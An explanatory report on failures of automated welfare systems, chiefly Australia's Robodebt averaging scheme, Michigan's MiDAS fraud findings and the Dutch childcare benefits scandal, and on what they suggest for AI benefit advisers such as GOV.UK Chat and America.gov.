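# Failures of automated benefits administration and what they teach about AI advisers

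## Background: benefits decisions, automation and AI advisers

Welfare agencies pay benefits to people who meet conditions in law, such as a low income or a disability. For decades they have used software to work out payments, compare claimants' records with other data and choose cases for checking. In several countries that software cut payments or created false debts on a large scale. Governments and charities now offer assistants that answer questions about the same benefits. An *AI adviser* is an assistant that runs on a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) and tells people, or the staff helping them, how a rule applies to a case. It does not decide entitlement. A *decision system* is software that sets, stops or reclaims a payment, or flags a case for such action.

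The decision system and the AI adviser are separate programs, often with separate owners, but both can affect the same claim. If the adviser gives someone a wrong answer about a deadline, they may miss it, and the decision system then stops the payment, as designed.

### One claim from start to finish

A mother in California with one child and irregular shifts in a café might apply for help with food through CalFresh. This is the state's name for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food benefit, which states run under federal rules. Applying would make her a *claimant*, a word that covers both applicants and people who already receive a benefit.

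She fills in an application, attends an interview, usually by phone, and sends in evidence such as payslips and a rent agreement. A caseworker at the county agency checks the evidence. (Charities also have caseworkers, who help people apply but don't make the decisions.) *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025), a paper on software for checking whether CalFresh decisions are lawful, groups the main conditions into income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. A state manual gives detailed rules for applying the law on each.

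Then comes the calculation. SNAP expects a household to put about 30% of its net income towards food, so in outline

monthly benefit = maximum allotment − 0.3 × net income

where net income is what remains after deductions for things like housing and childcare. With a maximum of $500 and a net income of $1,000 (round figures, for illustration), she gets $500 − $300 = $200 a month.

The agency sends her a notice with the decision and the reasons for it. Software or an opaque internal process may have produced the decision, and the notice is often the only public justification for how the agency applied the rules, as *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* points out.

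After approval, a recipient must report certain changes and file periodic reports on her household and income. If a report goes missing, her benefit can stop even though she still qualifies. Guarino's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* describes an online tool for people whose payments have stopped. The team tested it in California partly because the state's periodic reports, and the way its online portal handles them, make such problems easier to fix than in most states.

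Now suppose her net income rises to $1,200, a change she has to report, and the agency learns of it three months late. Her correct benefit was $140 a month, so the agency has paid her $60 a month too much, $180 in all. An *overpayment* is money an agency says it paid beyond what someone was entitled to and may reclaim as a debt. The agency's figure can be wrong if its income data is wrong. In SNAP, the agency can reclaim an overpayment even when its own mistake caused it.

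If she disagrees, she can ask for a review. In many systems the same agency reviews the decision first, a step Britain calls "mandatory reconsideration". In Michigan's unemployment insurance, a claimant can protest the first determination and then appeal against the agency's redetermination. The last stage is an independent appeal, before a judge or hearing officer who had no part in the decision. The record of a CalFresh hearing includes both the agency's original justification and the claimant's grounds for challenge.

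Suppose instead that her income never rose, but a wage file lists her one job twice. The agency counts the duplicate as a second wage and demands money back.

- The *burden of proof* is the duty to produce the evidence that settles a disputed fact. The agency reverses it if it makes her prove that she never had a second job.
- A *systematic error* is one fault in a rule, data source or model that gives the same wrong result to everyone in the same position. If the program that imports wages duplicates every job at a firm that has changed its name, all her colleagues on SNAP get false debts too.
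- *Contestability* is a person's practical ability to learn the basis of an output, dispute it before someone with power to change it, and have it corrected. She has it if the letter shows both entries and her complaint reaches an official who can delete one.

An agency reverses the burden of proof when it asserts a debt from years ago and expects the person to disprove it with payslips they no longer have. Asking an applicant for payslips does not reverse it, because she is claiming the money and still has the payslips.

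### Rules, scores and language models

The oldest kind of software in benefits offices applies fixed rules and matches data. A programmer writes the formula above into code, or writes a program that compares the income a claimant reported with the income an employer reported to the tax office and lists the differences. The same inputs always give the same output, so a mistake in a rule affects everyone the rule applies to.

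Several of the most famous failures were of this kind and involved no machine learning. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts by spreading annual income evenly across fortnights, needed only data matching and division. Michigan's unemployment agency accused thousands of people of fraud using a system that followed coded rules. Even the people who use a fixed formula may not understand it. Arkansas used one to set hours of home care under Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who sued the state, said in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked. De Liban was the state's opponent in court, but his complaint is specific.

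Statistical risk scoring instead uses past cases in which reviewers established whether the payment was right. A developer fits a model to these cases, the model estimates the chance of an error in each new case, and staff check the highest-scoring cases first. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) is a simulation study of this approach. States have a financial motive to adopt it because a 2025 federal law is due to make them pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits, at a rate that depends on their payment errors, unless Congress delays the change.

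A model's score can justify reviewing a case, but it cannot show that the payment is wrong. Suppose 10 in every 100 payments contain an error, and a model flags a group in which 30 in every 100 do. Reviewers who check the flagged payments will find errors three times as often as they would by checking payments at random. But 70 of every 100 people flagged are being paid correctly, and an agency that treats the flag as proof of an error will wrong all of them.

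Language models, the third kind, produce text. In a typical benefits assistant, a search program finds passages of official guidance that seem relevant to the question, and the model writes an answer from them. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, uses only guidance from the GOV.UK website and links to the pages behind each answer. The official guidance, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), still asks users to double-check answers because such tools can "hallucinate", or present false information with confidence. Two people in the same position may also get different answers because they worded the question differently, which does not happen with a fixed rule. Errors can still be systematic, because if a guidance page is out of date, everyone who asks gets the old rule.

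Real products mix these approaches. A model wrote the code for the tool Guarino describes, but the claimant who uses it clicks through a fixed decision tree. GOV.UK Chat points people to conventional calculators for childcare and maternity pay. Some products are hard to classify as advisers or decision systems. For example, Axios reports that Florida's lawmakers included an AI system for checking SNAP eligibility in the state's 2027 budget. Whether that system's output counts as advice or as part of a decision depends on who acts on it.

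### Information, advice and action

An assistant's help can range from general information to advice to acting for the person who asks. General information is the same for everybody, such as the fact that Pension Credit is a British benefit that tops up the income of poorer pensioners. Advice applies the rules to one person's facts. For example, an assistant might tell a woman that, given her savings and her husband's age, she would probably qualify and should claim this month. Acting for someone means filling in the form or sending it.

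The risks grow as an assistant moves from giving information to giving advice to filling in forms. A person given wrong information still has other chances to find out the truth. Advice can be wrong even when the assistant has the rule right, because it had no information about the claimant's husband. A wrong entry on a form puts a false statement on record in the claimant's name.

People will ask an AI assistant for information and advice in the same question, and a disclaimer does not stop them from acting on the reply. Developers often say that their assistants give only information. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), the launch announcement from the Government Digital Service, which built GOV.UK Chat, says the tool "does not attempt to provide advice". But the government's press release of the same day, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, includes the sample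 question "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?", the second half of which asks for advice. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), also by the Government Digital Service, reports that users said the tool felt more capable than they had expected of a government chatbot.

Other designs address personal circumstances directly. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) describes a prototype SNAP assistant with instructions based on Indiana's policy manual. The instructions told it to ask clarifying questions about the user's situation, and to refer the user to agency staff when an answer could have a large effect or carried a high risk of being wrong. America.gov, the US federal government's new chatbot, invites people to include their dates, state and circumstances. It also lets them upload letters from agencies and ask what they mean (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government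 now has an AI chatbot*). It can guide a person through an application but cannot file one.

That last limit may not hold for long. America.gov is due to offer forms, applications and renewals by early 2027, and the president has signed an order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the site (Robles, 2026, *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*). In Britain, the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) describes early work on simple transactions inside the chat, following the example of Ukraine's Diia.AI. According to the service's *GOV.UK app*, its first pilot of an assistant meant to move towards completing tasks was about careers for 16 to 24 year olds, not benefits.

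### Why mistakes hit claimants hard

Most people who claim an income-tested benefit have little or no savings, so a stopped payment can leave their rent unpaid the following week, and winning the case later does not undo that harm. Axios reports that people who wrongly lose benefits can go months without compensation even if they regain eligibility, and a slight mismatch between the incomes on two applications can be enough to remove someone who qualifies.

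Claimants' circumstances also change more often than the rules assume. A café worker's pay varies from week to week, and the worker may have to report each change. Stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks in SNAP and Medicaid are due in 2027, and they will add more forms and more dates on which a claim can fail.

Disability can make it hard for people to complete the paperwork and long calls their benefits depend on. Language is another obstacle. The New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Advancing Language Equity in Chatbot Design for New Jersey’s Public Services* (2026) reviewed state SNAP chatbots and found that some handled nuanced eligibility questions poorly and performed unevenly in Spanish.

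Human help is scarce. Some British government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) models access to SNAP as a queueing problem. An applicant who never gets through for the compulsory interview can lose the claim before anyone has assessed it.

All of this is also the argument for AI advisers. Many British pensioners do not claim what they are owed because they have not heard of the benefit or find the process daunting. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, which tests language models on 459 SNAP question scenarios, says that reliable models could mean fewer missed deadlines and wrongful denials, while unreliable ones would lead people to make decisions about their benefits based on false guidance. Claimants with no one else to ask gain the most from accurate advice but are also the least likely to notice errors in it.

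### Who uses AI advisers in late 2026

GOV.UK Chat is the clearest example of a national AI service for the public. Development began in 2023 using the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Claude, Anthropic's language model (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026). In two pilots, more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions, and some wanted to talk to an adviser who could see their records, which the service does not offer (Government Digital Service, *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). The Government Digital Service quietly opened the tool to users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 and officially launched it on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, and benefits were among the three most popular subjects.

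Those numbers are small compared with the app's 563,000 registered users that month, who must opt in to use the chat. In August the Government Digital Service still described the tool as experimental. It planned to start testing later in 2026 how to bring the tool to the GOV.UK website, where people without a smartphone could use it.

In the United States, the use of chatbots for benefits varies by state. Salas, Rivera and Singh examined the SNAP websites of all 50 states and six territories and found chatbots on 11, according to a Rutgers University summary of their study. Four of the chatbots supported Spanish, and one, Montana's, could screen for eligibility. The study, published in October 2025, gives little information about how many ran on language models rather than older software with scripted replies. In July 2025, Michigan's unemployment agency, which had earlier made the false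 fraud accusations, replaced a chatbot that had a limited database with a generative one. The new chatbot answers general questions and asks people to leave out claim numbers and other identifying details (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *UIA launches chatbot that leverages AI to provide key information*, 2025). Some states are also adding chatbots for questions about Medicaid eligibility.

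America.gov, which the White House launched on 29 September 2026, adds a federal assistant to these. It needs no account and draws on some 29,000 official websites. Scribner (2026) reports in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* that it runs on Google's Gemini and on Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Singapore began publicly testing its own government chatbot in August, and officials there said it would not replace helplines or officers, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026).

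Caseworkers use AI advisers too, in trials and increasingly in daily work. In Britain, the charity Citizens Advice has tried an assistant named Caddy, which drafts answers for its advisers. *SNAP scenarios*, by Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, contains the test questions from a US study of how a chatbot's accuracy affects that of the people it assists. When a caseworker uses an AI adviser, the claimant may never know that a model contributed to the answer.

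Some people skip official channels and ask ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude directly. Just over half of British adults say they use AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier, according to figures from the regulator Ofcom cited by the Government Digital Service. Those figures cover every kind of use, so they give only a rough idea of how many claimants ask about benefits this way. Someone who asks Claude the Pension Credit question may reach the same underlying model as a GOV.UK Chat user, but the answer won't be restricted to official guidance, and no benefits agency will see the question or the reply.

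## Robodebt: how a calculation error became mass debt

Robodebt is the popular name for a debt-recovery scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019. The government compared the earnings people had reported to Centrelink, the national benefits service, with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. Where the two differed, it assumed people had been overpaid and demanded the money back, often years later. The Department of Human Services ran Centrelink and designed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy and law.

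A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. The main source for how the scheme worked is the report's overview chapter, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

Before Robodebt, Human Services had for some years compared its records with tax data and chosen about 20,000 files a year for review, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the person and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to supply detailed pay information. Robodebt began with 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years to review at the old pace. Later budgets added five more financial years. The government expected the budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this scheme, and the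 savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

The Royal Commission thought the forecast was naive. A discrepancy doesn't always mean an overpayment, and the earlier reviews had probably already found most of the money.

### From tax record to debt collector

The details changed several times, but in outline the scheme worked like this:

1. The tax office supplied the amount each employer had reported paying the person, for a period that could be as vague as "this financial year".
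2. Software compared that amount with the earnings the person had reported to Centrelink fortnight by fortnight.
3. If they differed, Human Services sent a letter telling the person to go online and confirm or correct the employer's figure.
4. If the person did not reply, agreed with the figure or sent evidence that the department rejected, the software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period.
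5. Wherever this averaged income would have reduced the person's benefit, the software recorded an overpayment. The department could add a 10% penalty, which it called a "recovery fee".
6. The department deducted the debt from current benefits or demanded repayments from people who had left benefits. It could also seize tax refunds and send in private debt collectors.

Step 4 contains a *non-response default*, a rule that treats a claimant's silence as confirmation of the agency's suspicion. Claimants often had innocent reasons for not responding, because Human Services wrote to the addresses and online accounts it had on file, and people who had left benefits years before had moved house or stopped checking. Only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots made contact, so the department had good reason to expect that most people would face debts based on averages. By 27 January 2017, 76% of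 the people who had gone through the online version had debts based on averages, 99,404 people in all.

Replying to the letter could also lead to a false debt. The letter asked people to confirm what an employer had paid them, and many did so because the annual total was correct. Nobody warned them that the software would then spread that total over fortnights in which they had earned nothing. Moynihan's *Robodebt* describes a web page where, under the small print at the bottom, anyone who clicked "Next" admitted the overpayment and agreed to repay it. Many people clicked to find out how to dispute the debt.

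People who did try to dispute a debt needed payslips from up to five years earlier, although Centrelink's own website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some people did not want a former boss to learn that they had been on benefits. Schneider points out in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the department could have used its legal powers to obtain the records itself. Its staff also deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

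The online system had faults of its own. It sometimes deleted income people had already declared, and it could count the same wages twice when an employer's name appeared differently in two records. Human Services had planned to test the screens with users in 2017, after the full launch in September 2016. Because the debt notices did not explain the calculation, people had no way to find these mistakes.

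Many people first heard of their debt from a collector. The New Daily (2023) quotes a Centrelink-approved phone script that the collection firm Milton Graham used. The caller would state the amount and then say, "we require payment in full today."

### A worked example

In this example, which simplifies the benefit rules, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. She then loses her job, claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year, and correctly reports no income. If she earned more than A$150 in a fortnight while on the benefit, her payment would fall by 60 cents for every dollar above that amount.

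Her employer correctly tells the tax office that it paid her A$26,000 in the financial year. The software divides that by 26 and gets A$1,000.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit reduction on actual earnings | No benefit claimed | A$0 |
| Benefit reduction on averaged earnings | No benefit claimed | 0.6 × (A$1,000 − A$150) = A$510 |

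The software therefore finds an overpayment of A$510 in each fortnight on benefit, and

false debt = 13 × A$510 = A$6,630

A 10% penalty would raise the calculated debt to A$7,293, although she owes nothing. Averaging understates her income only in fortnights when she claimed no benefit, so the error does not cancel out over the year.

She would have had no debt if she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year and reported it, because the average would have matched her reports. She would also have had no debt if her employer had given the exact dates of her job, because the software would then have spread the A$26,000 over the 13 fortnights she worked. Averaging is therefore safe only for steady earnings over a precisely stated period. Employers did not have to state the period precisely, so the most important assumption was that earnings were steady.

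Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher at the Australian National University, tested that assumption for the Royal Commission using data from Social Services. According to ANU Reporter, the university's magazine, almost nobody with earnings during the scheme had completely stable ones, and many people were on benefits for only part of a financial year, like the woman in the example. Whiteford wrote in The Conversation that averaging suited students especially badly because the tax and academic years do not coincide. Governments had also amended the law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage people on benefits to take part-time and casual work, which produces uneven pay.

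Some people really had been overpaid, and averaging slightly uneven pay produces only a small error, so Whiteford's finding does not mean that every debt was wholly false. But nobody could tell from an averaged figure who had been overpaid or how much they owed.

### The two legal faults

Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's entitlement depended on what they earned in each fortnight. The rule was meant to support people when they had little or no income, even if they earned well at another time of year. An annual average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. To make the scheme lawful, the government would have had to ask Parliament to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits.

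The other fault was that Human Services reversed the burden of proof. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, adds that the department also applied the wrong standard of proof, because it had no evidence capable of proving the debts. (Terry Carney is a law professor who, as a tribunal member, ruled against the scheme in 2017, so he has a stake in the argument. The Federal Court later reached the same conclusion.)

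Either fault would have done less damage without the other. If the department had still needed proof, an officer would have asked the woman's employer when she had worked and closed the case. Far fewer people would have had a false debt to disprove if the calculation had been accurate.

The scheme's defenders inside government called income averaging a "last resort". Compliance officers had sometimes averaged income under the old system, and Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, accepts that the law allowed this as a last resort in very rare circumstances. Witnesses in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, described officers who averaged only after a thorough search had not found enough information. Under Robodebt, officials used the same phrase for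 averaging the income of anyone who had not answered a letter, without any search for more information.

The penalty had even less legal support. To charge it, the department needed evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income, and the Royal Commission found no sign that anyone had considered whether there was such evidence.

### How many people, and how much money

Published totals vary, and most of the variation comes from counting different things.

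| Source | People | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Commission, in barnoldlaw | about 381,000 | A$746 million | Refunds to people who had paid |
| Royal Commission, cited by Carney | 526,000 | A$1.751 billion | 794,000 debts, refunded or written off |
| Senate committee, 2022 | about 433,000 | A$1.73 billion | Debts raised |
| Minister, 2023 | about 526,000 | A$1.76 billion | Debts raised |

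The Senate committee's figures are in *Accountability and justice* (2022), which also reports that 381,000 people were pursued for almost A$752 million. The minister, Bill Shorten, gave his figures at a press conference, recorded in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

There were many more debts than people because one person could have several, with an average of about 1.5 by the Royal Commission's count. Not everyone paid. If the government collected and then refunded A$746 million of the A$1.751 billion, it cancelled the remaining A$1 billion or so before anyone paid it.

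It is also unclear who counts as a victim of the scheme. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) groups people by whether averaging produced all, part or none of their debt, and whether the department later recalculated the debt from better evidence. Someone whose debt was first calculated by averaging, then reduced but not eliminated when payslips arrived, could reasonably count as a victim of the scheme or as a person with a real overpayment. The counts of 433,000 and 526,000 people may differ because such cases were treated differently and because the larger count was made later.

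The settlements are in addition to these sums. In November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, the government settled a class action that recipients had brought a year earlier. The court approved the deal in June 2021, and recipients shared about A$112 million in 2022. The Royal Commission later obtained internal documents that neither the recipients nor their lawyers had seen. In 2024 two recipients, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought to have the settlement set aside, arguing that it had been unfair given the new evidence.

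That case also ended in a settlement, under which the government pays up to A$548.5 million without admitting liability. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Of the total, A$475 million is compensation, up to A$13.5 million covers legal costs and up to A$60 million covers administration. The applicants proposed giving A$71.25 million of the compensation to the company that funded the litigation, which would leave a little over A$403 million for recipients.

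Most payments will be modest. The notice proposed fixed payments of A$750 to A$1,750 for people who had paid debts they did not owe. People who had paid nothing, or no more than they turned out to owe, could get A$350 to A$1,000, but only with evidence that the false debt had harmed them in other ways. Anyone could ask for an individual assessment instead, with payments capped at A$50,000 for personal injury and A$20,000 for distress caused by a financial loss. The settlement also covers some close relatives of people whose deaths the debt contributed to. Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, expects the fixed payments to go out between October 2026 and March 2027. Individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028, more than a decade after many of the debts were raised.

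The New Daily (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Adding the A$1.751 billion in debts to the two settlements gives A$2.41 billion, but that includes about A$1 billion that the government never collected and had no right to. The government has paid or agreed to pay about A$1.4 billion in cash, and more than half of that returns people's own money.

### How the warnings failed

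Lawyers at Social Services first warned in late 2014, before the scheme existed, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Policy staff also warned that debts calculated this way could be wrong. In February 2015 Human Services told ministers in writing that the proposal would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, agreed that the two departments should develop the proposal and the necessary legal changes together.

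By early March the warning had disappeared. The version that went to a Cabinet committee did not mention averaging. It said that no legislation was needed and that the way the government assessed income would stay the same. The committee approved it on 25 March 2015.

Compliance officers told managers in early 2016, in person and in writing, that the department was raising debts without proof, and Moynihan reports that the agency's leaders dismissed their concerns. The department sent letters to about 1,000 people in the last part of the trial and, after the online launch, to 20,000 a week. By Christmas newspapers were reporting many demonstrably false debts, and one report described a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the human services minister about the averaging error, the missing payslips and the unfair penalties.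 The government used the media to attack people who complained, and ministers insisted that the system had not changed.

#### Tribunal rulings that changed nothing

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could remake the decision. Kyrou, a judge, counts 431 first-level decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging as proof of a debt and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances, so close to four in five went against the department. But there was only roughly one such decision for every thousand people with a debt, and hardly anyone outside those cases knew of them because the tribunal did not publish first-level rulings.

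In March 2017 Carney, sitting as the tribunal member, asked Human Services to address specific questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions left two of the questions unanswered. He ruled the method unlawful. The department's lawyers decided they had no grounds for appeal, but the department continued to average other recipients' income.

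Human Services treated the other rulings the same way. It corrected each debt as the tribunal directed, appealed none of the adverse first-level decisions and did not mention them to the tribunal in later cases. It justified this by pointing out that not every tribunal member rejected averaging. An appeal could have settled the question for everyone, and that seems to be partly why the department avoided one. In May 2018 an internal recommendation opposed an appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The law required the department's secretary to consider relevant tribunal decisions, but nobody told the secretary about these. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read the key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

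Some people contested their debts and won, but their success did not help others whose debts contained the same error. The Federal Court judge who approved the first settlement held that the government could have avoided much of the hardship by heeding the rulings or appealing against them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* now quotes this part of the judgment to officials.

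#### An Ombudsman who was misled

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017 that included the question of whether the scheme was legal. Social Services then obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers. The lawyer wrote that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort" if a person had not supplied information, and cited no statute or case.

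The department sent the Ombudsman the new opinion and withheld the one from 2014. When the Ombudsman's staff pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over and wrote that Human Services had since removed the legal problem by adjusting the process so that people could correct the tax data. But the plan had included that opportunity from the start.

In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised many technical problems but concluded that the scheme's rules matched the law. Ministers cited the report against critics for the next two years. LSJ, the Law Society of New South Wales's journal, notes that the Royal Commission found weaknesses in the Ombudsman's own procedures, and Human Services staff had contributed heavily to the report's text. When the Ombudsman raised legality again in 2018, the department persuaded the office not to mention it in a follow-up report.

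#### What finally stopped it

One tribunal ruling did prompt Social Services to ask the law firm Clayton Utz for an opinion. The member who made the ruling, in mid-2018, relied on an article by Carney to find averaging unlawful. In a draft delivered that August, the firm said that the department could not determine entitlement by averaging employers' figures. Nobody acted on the draft or had it finalised.

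The scheme ended because two recipients went to the Federal Court. In the first case, Masterton, government lawyers advised in March 2019 that averaging could not prove the debt. Human Services recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling, but also agreed to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. In September he advised that an average could establish a debt only with further evidence that the person's pay had been steady over exactly the period the employer had declared. The government then conceded the second case, Amato, and the court declared that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

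On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts based on averaged data alone. That was 32 months after Carney's ruling and about five years after the first legal advice. The government announced refunds only after the Solicitor-General advised, in May 2020, that it was bound to lose part of the class action.

### The corruption findings of March 2026

The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, including a legal framework for automated government decisions. In a sealed chapter, it also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In April 2024 the anti-corruption commission decided to take no action. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and an independent former judge reopened the matter. The six and 33 other witnesses gave evidence to the new investigation in private. Allegations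 had to be proved on the balance of probabilities, and this standard was applied with extra care because they were serious.

The commission announced the outcome on 11 March 2026 in *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*. Two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct:

- Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015. He told them that the revised proposal would not involve averaging, although he knew that averaging was central to it. He also deleted the reference to averaging from the Cabinet document and added the statement that the assessment of income would not change.
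- Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, or attempted to. She left the 2014 legal advice out of the first response and approved a second that she knew to be misleading.

Neither will face prosecution on the commission's referral. Some of the most important evidence was their admissions to the commission, which a criminal court could not hear. The remaining evidence was not enough to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

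The other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct:

- Catherine Halbert, also of Social Services, prepared the misleading response to the Ombudsman. The commission accepted that she may have done so honestly, since she had to piece together events from documents and from what colleagues told her.
- Annette Musolino was the chief lawyer at Human Services. The Royal Commission had found that she dishonestly held back legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018.
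- Kathryn Campbell headed Human Services. One allegation was that she had stopped the consultancy PwC from delivering a critical report so that the Ombudsman would not see it. The commission thought it more likely that another senior official had done this without her.
- Scott Morrison had, in the Royal Commission's view, allowed Cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask why the legal warning had gone. The anti-corruption commission found that he was entitled to rely on the departments' assurance, in a budget submission with 51 proposals, that no new law was needed.

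The two commissions disagree most sharply over what officials believed in March 2015. The Royal Commission thought it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed the plan no longer needed new legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that the Social Services officials Withnell had misled soon realised averaging was still in the plan, and that they had accepted the "last resort" argument by the time Cabinet approved the plan. On that account, Morrison's department would probably have reassured him if he had asked.

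The four clearances concern corruption, not whether the scheme was lawful or competently run. The anti-corruption commission agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms and also described serious maladministration. It attributed Withnell's conduct partly to a compliance branch that had a "profound ignorance" of social security law and failed to involve the department's own lawyers properly, and to a senior manager who pressed staff to meet an unrealistic timetable. It concluded that if anyone had sought competent independent legal advice before the proposal went to Cabinet, the scheme would very likely not have gone ahead without a change in the law, if at all.

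## Failures in other benefits systems and their common causes

In October 2013, about two years before Australia's Robodebt scheme began, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched a $47 million computer system that, like Robodebt, spread people's earnings over a period and treated the result as fact. Agencies in the Netherlands, Arkansas and Britain made different mistakes, and comparing the four cases helps to separate the faults of software from those of law and management.

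### Michigan: fraud findings by default

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) processed unemployment claims and checked them for fraud by comparing claimants' reports with other records. Its income-spreading rules produced many false matches, according to a summary of the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals ruling in a lawsuit by claimants.

When the software found a mismatch, it sent the person an online multiple-choice questionnaire that did not explain why they were suspected. The agency had programmed the software with "logic trees", or chains of if-then rules. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), these rules led to a finding of fraud if the person chose certain answers or did not return the questionnaire. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan had held earlier in the same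 litigation that the rules required a fraud finding whenever someone failed to respond.

When claimants didn't respond, Robodebt assigned them a debt, while Michigan's system made a finding of fraud. A finding of fraud is a judgment about intent, and someone who never saw the questionnaire could not have shown any intent by leaving it unanswered.

The finding stopped any current benefit at once and carried a penalty of four times the disputed sum. A person accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could therefore owe $5,000 including the repayment. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds, and it often had not checked that the person had received its notice.

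MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud before the agency switched off automatic decisions in August 2015. In late 2016 the agency reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reports that 2,571 people were due refunds totalling $5.4 million.

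The 93% applies only to the cases in that review. *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, published by SBAM, a small-business association in the state, reports the results of a broader review of fraud findings against 49,910 people, none of whom had appealed.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
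| All | 62,784 | 70% |

Findings that involved an investigator were wrong about half as often. The investigators may not explain all of that difference, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and a 44% error rate is still far too high for fraud findings. The review also shows that a lack of appeals is weak evidence that findings are correct, since most of these 62,784 findings were wrong and nobody had contested them.

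Since August 2015, the agency has required trained staff to review every potential fraud case. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people wrongly accused could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights (Associated Press, *State can be sued over fraud accusations*, 2022).

### The Netherlands: full repayment for small faults

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, based on the income and childcare hours they expect, and the tax authority settles the amount after the year ends. The benefit can exceed €10,000 a year, and parents pass most of it on to a nursery or childminding agency. A parent who has to repay a full year's benefit has therefore already spent most of it.

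In December 2020 a committee of the Dutch parliament published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), its report on how the tax authority had treated parents it suspected of fraud. The government resigned the following month. Tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation.

Some parents came under suspicion because of a statistical model that the tax authority used from 2013. The model learned from past cases to score applications for risk, and staff checked those with the highest scores. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that officials who received a high-scoring file were not told why it had scored highly.

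Other parents came under suspicion without the use of any model. A team of investigators looked for childminding agencies they believed were organising fraud, then stopped benefit payments to the families who used them. The National Ombudsman examined one such investigation in 2017 and criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families.

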